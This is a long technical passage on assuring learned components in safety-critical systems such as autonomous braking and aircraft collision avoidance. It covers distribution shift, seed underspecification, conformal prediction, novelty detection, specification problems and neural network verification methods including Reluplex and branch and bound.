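A different bound applies if no input is more than M times as dense under Q as under P. With densities p and q, this means q(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every x, so

Q(E) = ∫ q(x) dx ≤ M·∫ p(x) dx = M·P(E)

where both integrals run over E. If night images make up 5% of the data but 50% of use, and are otherwise the same, M is 10. An error of 10⁻⁴ can then become at most 10⁻³.

The result is much worse when the data omit a condition entirely. Suppose the error under P is 10⁻⁴, and 1% of operation takes place in snow, which developers never sampled. If the network fails on every snowy image, its error in use is 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01, or about 10⁻². The total variation distance is 0.01, so the first inequality gives nearly the same figure. The density bound does not apply, because no finite M exists for images with zero density under P. The average number of wrong outputs rises from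 about 7 an hour to about 730, and nearly all of them occur in snow, when the car has no working obstacle detection.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a version of the first inequality with twice the total variation distance and an extra term for changes in the right answers. If engineers mount the camera higher, for example, an obstacle at the same place in the image is at a different distance, so the right answer for the same image changes.

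Both bounds are hard to use because each depends on a number that developers rarely know. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The limit M is usually an assumption, which *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes as common in sensitivity analysis.

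Ben-David and colleagues therefore propose a smaller distance, which counts only those differences that a chosen class of classifiers could detect. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The estimate has a sampling error of up to

4·√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of inputs from each source, 1 − δ is the confidence, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Even for d = 100, far simpler than a camera network, a million inputs from each source leave an error term above 0.2 at 95% confidence. This is useless for supporting an error rate of 10⁻⁴. The bound also contains the combined error of the best single classifier for both sources, which developers cannot measure without labels from the new one.

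These are worst-case bounds, and real networks often do better. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that such bounds may often be too pessimistic, since a model can succeed on inputs that do not overlap with its training data if the two are related in a deeper way. A network trained only on dry roads may well recognise a lorry on a wet one. But held-out accuracy provides no evidence that it will, so engineers need other evidence before they can claim this in an assurance case.

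### Equal on held-out data, different in use

The four-unit braking network shows why held-out data cannot establish how a network behaves outside the training distribution. Suppose all the examples have speeds below 30 m/s, and we add a fifth unit to the score, w·max(0, v − 30). The unit outputs zero on every example, so neither training nor held-out testing can determine w. At 40 m/s, the network still allows 12.5 m too little for stopping if w = 0, but allows the right distance if w = 1.25. The two networks have identical accuracy under P, and which one the developers get depends only on chance or the settings of the training program.

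D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered images. The spread depended on the kind of change, and for brighter images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

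D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the last training stage. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

Later work has found the effect in larger models and in speech. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy adapted a speech recogniser with six different seeds. On held-out recordings from the training source, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On another collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. Doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

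The seed may also affect what engineers can prove. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of test inputs for which a tool could prove that small changes to them do not alter the network's decision. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8%. After retraining, engineers therefore have to repeat the stress tests and proofs even if held-out accuracy is the same as before.

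### Covering the operational design domain

Dietterich proposes that developers divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as night driving in rain, and collect enough examples of each instead of taking whatever data is available. If the error in scenario k is at most eₖ, and the scenario makes up a share qₖ of operation, the error in use is at most the sum of all qₖ·eₖ, which cannot exceed the largest eₖ. Developers can therefore bound the error in use without knowing how often each scenario occurs.

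Bounding the error rate in each scenario separately takes a lot of data, however. Suppose there are 500 scenarios and the error rate in each must be at most 10⁻⁴. For 95% confidence in all 500 bounds at once, it is enough to allow each bound a 0.05/500 = 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong. Each scenario then needs ln(10,000)/10⁻⁴ ≈ 92,000 independent images without an error, or about 46 million images in all. The images within each scenario must also resemble those the system encounters in use.

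The National Academies want public datasets divided into scenarios, each with a measure of the harm that could result. Developers would then train a component to keep the risk (harm times probability) below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. The Academies warn that a single model that is safe across the whole range may be too conservative to perform well.

To check behaviour between the examples, Dietterich suggests comparing the network f with a straight line. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂, engineers find the largest value over all α between 0 and 1 of

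|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (α·f(x₁) + (1 − α)·f(x₂))|

A small value means that the network does nothing unexpected between the two examples. This check would expose the narrow failure near 17.3 m/s that ordinary tests of the braking network missed, but only if engineers compute the maximum exactly rather than sampling it. Dietterich cautions that the available methods may not scale to large networks. The check also assumes that the right answer changes almost linearly between neighbours, which is plausible for distance and speed but much less so for pixels.

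A list of scenarios may also be incomplete. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024), Sahu and Carlan examined a network that marks railway tracks in images. They listed labels for weather, lighting and objects, and found that 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%) occurred together in the data. But the weather labels covered only sunny, rainy and cloudy conditions, not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score for marking the correct areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%, where 100% is a perfect match. Also, a pair counts as covered if it appears in a single image, so even full coverage would not have supported an error rate for each pair.

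Ryan and McDermid go further and doubt that a human description of the domain is the right starting point. Conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, may not be difficult for a network, and a network may fail where people see no difficulty. In one of their examples, a detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. They suggest examining the trained network to find where it is reliable, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

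### Reweighting the test results

If developers know how the test distribution P differs from the distribution in use Q, they can correct for the difference by weighting each result from an existing test set by q(x)/p(x), as in importance sampling. The weighted average estimates the error under Q.

In the earlier example, night images make up 5% of the data but 50% of the images in use. A test set of 10,000 images then has 500 night images, and reweighting counts each of them ten times. If the network gets all 10,000 images right, the night error is at most 3/500, or 0.6%, so the error bound for all driving is about 0.3% rather than the unweighted 0.03%. Reweighting corrects a bound that was too low, but it adds no information about driving at night.

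In *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), Kepplinger and Vidyashankar set out what reweighting requires. The data must include some examples from every region of inputs that matters in use, so reweighting cannot help with snow that nobody sampled. The right answer for a given input must not change, and developers cannot verify this without labelled examples from use. Estimates of the ratio q/p are also very prone to error. Images have a million values each, so developers can hardly estimate the ratio directly and usually have to rely on a few labels such as day and night. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar replace the assumption that right answers stay fixed with a weaker one, that the distribution in use stays within a chosen distance of two reference distributions, but they acknowledge that the unlabelled data cannot verify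 this either.

### Prediction sets with a stated coverage rate

Conformal prediction makes the component's uncertainty part of its output. The component gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage rate.

Suppose developers want 99% coverage. They take 999 labelled images not used in training, called the calibration set, and record the score the network gives each image's right label. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of these recorded scores. If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely, the score of the new image's right label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the right label only if that rank is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 1%.

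This argument works for any network, however poor, because a poor network produces larger sets. A car could use the same method to get an interval of possible distances and brake for the shortest. But with 99% coverage at 20 images a second, the interval would miss the true distance in about 720 images an hour. Developers can choose higher coverage, but limiting misses to one in a million requires about a million calibration images.

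The stated coverage rate is an average over all inputs, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that it does not imply the same coverage within a subgroup. If 10% of images are corrupted, coverage can be 90% overall with 100% on the clean images and 0% on the corrupted ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this mixture of clean and corrupted images. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell below that on images where the classifier was unreliable. A modified method improved coverage on those images without larger prediction sets.

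*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some conformal methods for object detectors calibrate only the position or class of objects the detector has found. A pedestrian the detector misses would therefore not count against the stated coverage rate.

When conditions change, exchangeability fails and coverage can fall without warning. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that conformal predictions met their stated coverage rate on test images from the original source but not on images from a different one. Coverage also failed when the researchers kept the images and changed only how common each diagnosis was. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), coverage on foggy images ranged from about 40% to 97%, depending on the method and setting. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*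 (2026) reports that its driving detector also performed worse on a different dataset.

Developers can restore the coverage rate by recalibrating, but they need labelled data from the new conditions. Labels sometimes arrive quickly, as in the National Academies' example of predicting where other cars and pedestrians will go, since the true path is available within seconds. But when a network misses an obstacle, developers get no such label unless another sensor detects the obstacle or the car hits it.

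### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The remaining proposal is to let the network handle familiar inputs and have a detector flag the rest. One common detector compares the network's internal values for a new input with those for the training examples, and flags the input if even the nearest examples are far away.

Sahu and Carlan measured such a detector on a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in ordinary images and 32.6% when they added artificial snow. Among the snowy images that the detector accepted, the network missed 7.9%, which is still more than twice the original rate. The car would also need another way to handle the images that the detector rejected. The detector helped much less against deliberate attacks. Altered images of other signs passed as stop signs 25.8% of the time without it and about 22.5% with it.

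An input can also look familiar and still lead to an error. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 versions of a classifier for radar images and compared each version's accuracy on new data with the share of inputs that its detector classified as familiar. Only one of the datasets showed a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak, at 0.30 to 0.36. *ODP-Bench* (2025) similarly reports that methods for predicting a model's accuracy from unlabelled data fail when the model can rely on a misleading association, such as one between an object and its usual background.

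The car in the earlier example spends 1% of its time in snow and fails on every snowy image. A detector that flags 90% of those images leaves 0.1% of all images both unfamiliar and unflagged, so the rate of undetected errors is still about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the held-out figure. If the detector also flags 1% of familiar images by mistake, it raises about 700 false alarms an hour, and the car needs a safe response to each. Dietterich considers detection methods for images much improved but says that none can guarantee to detect all novelty. To support the 90% figure, testers must measure it on a sample of unfamiliar inputs, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of.

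## What there is to prove about a learned component

A proof needs a specification, and engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write one. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a mathematically precise property. The hand-written braking rule can serve as the property for the small braking network, but nobody has such a rule for a camera network that must detect pedestrians.

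### Why no formula defines a pedestrian

Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* quotes this definition and suggests that developers may have to write "person" instead of "pedestrian" to express what they mean. For instance, a car must also stop for someone in a wheelchair, who is not on foot.

Even a perfect definition in words would not be enough, because the network receives pixel values. A developer could write that a pedestrian has a head, a torso, arms and legs, but would then have to define a leg. Such a definition explains one concept that nobody can specify using others that nobody can specify either, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the grounding problem. A formula over pixels would have to cover people at every distance, in any clothes, posture and light, and exclude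 statues and posters. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They add that if anyone could write such a formula, developers could program the detector from it and would not need machine learning.

A labelled dataset needs no definition of a pedestrian, since people can recognise one without it. But a formal specification must settle which outputs are acceptable for every input it covers. An image with a million pixel values, each at one of 256 levels, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Most of these are noise that no camera would record, but no formula separates them from the rest. The white paper treats the dataset as part of the specification and therefore expects it to be complete. To check completeness, engineers would need to describe everything the dataset should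 contain, which again requires a definition of a pedestrian.

Researchers usually extend the labels by assuming that images very close to a labelled one share its label. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) compares this to learning an extremely overfitted specification, because the assumption covers only a small neighbourhood of each example.

### Bounds and monotonicity

Engineers can still write partial specifications, which require something of a component without fixing all its outputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general form. A specification consists of a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output, and a network N meets it if

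for every x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(N(x))

The simplest kind is an input-output bound. Let s(d, v) be the score of the four-unit braking network, which brakes when the score is zero or more. One bound is

if 15 ≤ v ≤ 20 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 19, then s(d, v) ≥ 0

This is true because the score rises with speed and falls with distance, so its lowest value is 1.625, at 15 m/s and 19 m. The bound covers infinitely many inputs, and the version of the network with the hidden failure near 17.3 m/s violates it.

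Monotonicity compares two inputs. A nearer obstacle never means less braking if

d ≤ d′ implies s(d, v) ≥ s(d′, v)

Engineers can require this without knowing the right braking distance, but a network that never brakes also satisfies it. The version with the hidden failure satisfies it too, because near 17.3 m/s the added term lowers the score by the same amount at every distance. To catch that failure, engineers would also have to require that a higher speed never leads to less braking.

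*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. One of the contest's benchmarks, from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, includes both kinds of property for networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last.

Neither property applies directly to a network that takes camera images, because distance is not one of its inputs and "nearer" does not correspond to a simple change in pixel values. A statement about all possible pixel values would also cover images that are just noise. Xie and colleagues point out that counterexamples to such global statements often look nothing like real data, so they have little value.

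### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that a network's decision does not change within a small region around one input. For an image x₀, a limit ε and a decision f, it requires that

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x) = f(x₀)

With ε = 0.004, a proof rules out every attack of that size on this image, including those that random tests miss. It needs no definition of a pedestrian. But the reference is the label that the network itself gives to x₀, as the definition in *Mining Verdict Boundaries* makes explicit, and this label may be wrong.

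The braking network shows how robustness and correctness can differ. Let the distance vary by up to 1 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s:

- At 28 m and 20 m/s, the lowest score in the region is 0.06. The network brakes throughout, which is right.
- At 97 m and 40 m/s, the highest score in the region is −1.9, so the network drives on throughout. The car needs 100 m to stop, so the network is robustly wrong.
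- At 29.5 m and 20 m/s, the network brakes, but at 30.5 m it does not. It is not robust here, although both decisions agree with the hand-written rule.

Any useful controller must change its decision somewhere in its input space, so it cannot be robust everywhere. A network can also be robust on an image and still classify it wrongly, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is both right and provably robust.

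Whether a perception error is dangerous depends on what the car does with the output. Suppose a camera network reports 60 m for an obstacle 50 m away. At 20 m/s, the 10 m error is harmless at that moment, because the car should not brake yet at either distance. If the network still overstates the distance by 2 m near the braking threshold, the car may hit the obstacle, because delays use up 4 m of the 5 m margin, leaving only 1 m. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) suggests that perception should detect everything that affects control decisions and nothing else, but notes that it is unclear how to write this requirement in a formal language.

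### How much a proved region covers

The proved regions can be very small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, networks sort images of indoor objects into 20 classes. A tool must prove that the class stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, up to 0.00001 m along one axis or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The proposers calculated the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and let all pixels vary independently between these limits. The resulting region contains every image from the movement, along with many that no camera position would produce.

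Each proof covers movements of up to 0.00001 m in either direction, a distance that a car at 20 m/s travels in half a microsecond. If the car's camera takes 20 images a second, the car moves 1 m between images. Covering that metre for a single scene would take 50,000 proofs, each spanning 0.00002 m. Tools may be able to handle larger movements, since the proposers chose these sizes for a competition, but the sizes are far smaller than the movements in ordinary driving.

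*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports a similar problem with regions around reference images, which were too small to cover the test set. It proposes defining a region by an activation pattern, meaning which units are active and inactive for typical examples of a class. Such patterns covered 84% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. However, the patterns come from the network under test. If a classifier uses snow as evidence for bears, its pattern for "bear" may well include units that respond to snow.

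For text, it is hard to connect a region of numbers with a meaning. In safeNLP, another benchmark in the competition, one network has to recognise questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers. The proposers made variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase it. They drew the smallest box around the variants' embeddings, and the tool has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

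Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and "Are you a robot?" lay at (0.2, 0.7) and "Am I talking to a machine?" at (0.4, 0.5). The box would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second. If "Is a person typing this?" lay at (0.5, 0.6), the proof would not cover it, although it means the same thing. If "Do you like robots?" lay at (0.3, 0.6), the proof would guarantee that the network misclassifies it. Whether the box matches the meaning depends on Sentence-BERT and on the choice of variants, and the verification tool checks neither.

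### What the VNN-LIB 2.0 format can express

Most verification tools read properties in a common file format, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions a counterexample would have to meet, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input meets them all. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises version 1.0 because engineers have to negate each property by hand, as they still do in version 2.0.

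Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output. Monotonicity involves two runs of the same network, which makes it what *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) calls a hyperproperty. Engineers had to merge two copies into one larger network before they could verify it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the tool then checks a different file from the one that runs in use. In version 2.0, an engineer can declare the braking network twice, mark the copies as equal and list three conditions:

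v = v′, d ≤ d′, s(d, v) < s(d′, v′)

If no inputs satisfy all three, a nearer obstacle never means less braking.

Version 2.0 also lets engineers compare a network with its retrained version, set conditions on values inside a network, and handle networks with several inputs, such as an image and a speed. It gives every query an exact mathematical meaning and requires engineers to state the type of number used. Many tools calculate with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results, so a property proved with these tools can be false of the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues list four benchmarks that were available only in the new format, including one on monotonicity. Version 2.0 does not help engineers define a pedestrian, because its conditions are still comparisons between numbers.

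### Specifying the system instead

Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers may not need to specify the perception component. They argue that engineers should specify the whole system instead. For example, a specification could require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, without mentioning the learned component.

Engineers can write such requirements in temporal logic, a language for claims about behaviour over time. The operator G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment", optionally within a time limit. If g is the true gap between the car and the obstacle and d the measured distance, two requirements for the braking car are

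G (g > 0)

G (d ≤ v²/(2a) + m → F≤0.2 s full braking)

The first rules out a collision, and the second requires full braking within 0.2 seconds of the measured distance reaching the threshold.

Temporal logic can also express requirements for perception. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the Tempe collision, in which the system kept changing the pedestrian's class. Engineers could require each object to keep its class from one image to the next. But this requirement only covers consistency, so a system that labelled the pedestrian as a vehicle in every image would satisfy it.

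Specifying the whole system moves much of the difficulty into the model of the environment. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, one of them can always hit the car, so every design fails. Seshia and colleagues expect such permissive models to produce too many false alarms, and they doubt that engineers can list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. They propose looking for assumptions that would guarantee the requirement and that the car can monitor as it drives. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that tests perception components inside a simulated system. The simulation data include the position of every pedestrian, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but engineers must show that the simulated pedestrians look and behave enough like real ones.

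The proof also needs to assume that the camera network overstates the distance by at most 1 m near the braking threshold, which is all the margin allows at 20 m/s. This assumption is a specification for the network, and it is much narrower than "detect pedestrians" because it limits only overstatements, and only where they can cause this collision. But the specification refers to the true distance, which engineers cannot express as a formula over pixels, so they have to support the assumption with measurements.

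*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes how to derive requirements for pedestrian detection from the risk of a crash. For each driving scenario, engineers set a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing, accounting for lighting, clothing and how much of a person is hidden. But *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, found that breaking requirements down to the level of data and annotations can be very difficult, and that learned components sometimes receive requirements they cannot meet.

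### Using trained networks in the specification

Some researchers use another trained network to supply the missing definition. Xie and colleagues train a network g to recognise stop signs and then verify the driving network f against the rule

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

They recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. If neither recognises a stop sign partly covered by snow, f can satisfy the rule while the car drives past the sign.

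A generative model, which produces images from a few numbers, can supply the true distance. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The tool must prove that, for a small range of true distances and surroundings, the estimated distance stays within a slightly wider range. Engineers can write this bound because the distance is now an input.

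The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. If verification fails, engineers can inspect the counterexample to see whether the generator or the tested network is at fault, but a successful proof provides no counterexample to inspect. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares generated images with held-out images from a simulator and states that no formal guarantee connects its models to the camera they replace.

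Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write specifications in terms of learned concepts. One of their rules requires that whenever a classifier labels an image "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in it than "ears". They measure the strength of each concept with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. A similar rule for pedestrians could mention legs and a torso, and the definition of a leg would then come from CLIP's training data. They also fit a linear map (plus a constant) from the classifier's internal values to CLIP's by minimising the average error over a set of training images, which does not limit the error on any particular new image.

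## How properties of a neural network are proved

Engineers can give a network and its specification to a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that the specification holds for every input it covers. Even a small range of inputs contains far too many values to try one by one, so verifiers calculate with whole ranges at once.

### A proof by hand

Suppose part of a brake controller turns an input x between 0 and 2 into the command

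y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The command must never be negative. This is in fact true, since y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A verifier can prove it in four steps:

1. It negates the property and asks whether any x in [0, 2] gives y < 0. Such an x would be a counterexample.
2. It pushes bounds through the layers. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Because x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, which neither proves the property nor disproves it.
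3. It splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit becomes active. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x − 1) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at least 0, so y is at least 0. For x in [1, 2], ReLU(x) is at least 1 and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.
4. It stops with a proof, because neither half contains a counterexample and together they cover the whole range.

If the specification had required y ≥ 0.1, a single run at x = 0 would have given y = 0, a counterexample. Many verifiers start with such runs, choosing inputs as an attacker would, because one counterexample proves that the network violates the specification.

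### Straight lines instead of intervals

The bound in step 2 is loose because it combines two values that cannot occur together. The first unit outputs 0 only at x = 0, and the second outputs 1 only at x = 2. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this looseness by bounding each unit with straight lines, so the bounds still depend on x.

Let the input z of a ReLU unit lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and outputs 0. In both cases the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and its output lies between two lines:

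αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the brake example, the first unit is stable and outputs x. For the second, z = x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2 = x/2. This gives y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative on [0, 2], so the straight lines prove the property without a split.

They are not always enough. If x may range from −1 to 2, both units are unstable. The first unit is then at least αx, and the second is at most (x + 1)/3, so

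y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/3

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its lowest value over the range is either −α, at x = −1, or 2α − 1, at x = 2. The best choice is α = 1/3, which gives a lower bound of −1/3. This is much tighter than the −1 from intervals but still does not prove the property.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with one of its lines, written in terms of the previous layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Each unstable unit has its own α. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois, adjusts all the α values by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

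### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In the example with x from −1 to 2, it can complete the proof with one split, based on whether the first unit is active. If x ≤ 0, both units output 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the earlier bound of x/2 applies.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards those where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again. It can split the range of an input or the state of a unit. Splitting inputs works well when there are few, because halving each of five ranges gives only 32 boxes. Halving the ranges of all 3,072 values in a small colour image would give 2^3072 boxes, so verifiers usually split units for images. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, uses input splits on small networks and unit splits on larger ReLU networks.

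In the worst case, the verifier has to examine all 2ⁿ combinations of n unstable units. In practice, each split narrows the ranges of other units and often makes some of them stable, so the verifier may need to examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Graphics processors help because they can compute bounds for many cases at once.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting is sound but not complete, because it may return "unknown". Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest value exactly.

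### Reluplex

An older approach treats the network as a set of equations and searches for a solution. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities, to networks with ReLU units. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution.

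Reluplex gives each unit two variables, b for its input and f for its output, which must satisfy f = max(0, b). The search may temporarily violate this constraint. Suppose engineers ask whether the brake command y can reach 0.5. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = x − 1 and y = f₁ − f₂, and the search can start at x = 0, where y is 0. The solver first raises y to 0.5 and, to keep the last equation true, raises f₁ to 0.5. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which violates the constraint, so the solver raises b₁ to 0.5. This makes x = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5, which is consistent with f₂ = 0. All the conditions now hold, so the solver has shown, without splitting, that the brake command can reach 0.5.

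If Reluplex keeps having to repair the same unit, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. In the experiments, it split after five repairs of the same unit. When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier split caused it and can often undo several splits at once. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the units often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

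The paper that introduced Reluplex compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about networks for aircraft, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers, Gurobi, answered three.

Verifiers based on linear bounds and branch and bound have since overtaken this approach, but it still influences some tools. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, combines bounds on the units with the way SMT solvers learn from contradictions. It came second in the 2025 contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and fourth in 2026.

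### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. It is easy to check a proposed input by running the network on it, but finding one that satisfies the conditions can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof translates logical puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT problem, each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

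1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for n clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the sum can reach n. Additional units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

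Engineers should therefore not expect any future verifier to be both complete and fast on all networks. But the theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that any particular network is hard to verify, or that large networks are always harder than small ones. It also does not rule out incomplete methods, such as a single round of linear bounds, which are fast because they may end without an answer. Engineers can also choose or train a network to be easier to verify.

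### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. They trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

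Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The advice is the option with the lowest score. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks is used.

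The inputs have clear physical meanings, so engineers could write specifications that would be impossible for a camera network. Katz and colleagues examined ten properties:

- Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.
- Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option under similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it settled.
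- Properties 3 and 4 require a network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested.
- Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network in one region. For example, property 5 requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved four of these six, taking 50 hours for property 6, and ran out of time on property 7. After 11 hours it found a counterexample to property 8.

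Where the network violated property 8, it disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. They accepted the behaviour that violated property 2, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The verifier's refutation of property 2 was correct, but the property did not express what the developers wanted.

Property 1 also shows that a proof can take far less work in practice than in the worst case. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but Reluplex made only 1.5 million splits for the 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network. Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. In one test of local robustness, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and 4 hours when it could vary by 0.1.

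The annual competition still uses these networks. Ladner and colleagues report 186 instances in 2026, covering four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Some of the original runs took days or never finished, but the time limit is now 116 seconds. Three verifiers settled all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

A new benchmark tests these networks for monotonicity, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 of its instances. Proofs of the first ten properties evidently left other questions about the networks unanswered. Those proofs also cover only the advice the networks give, not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision.

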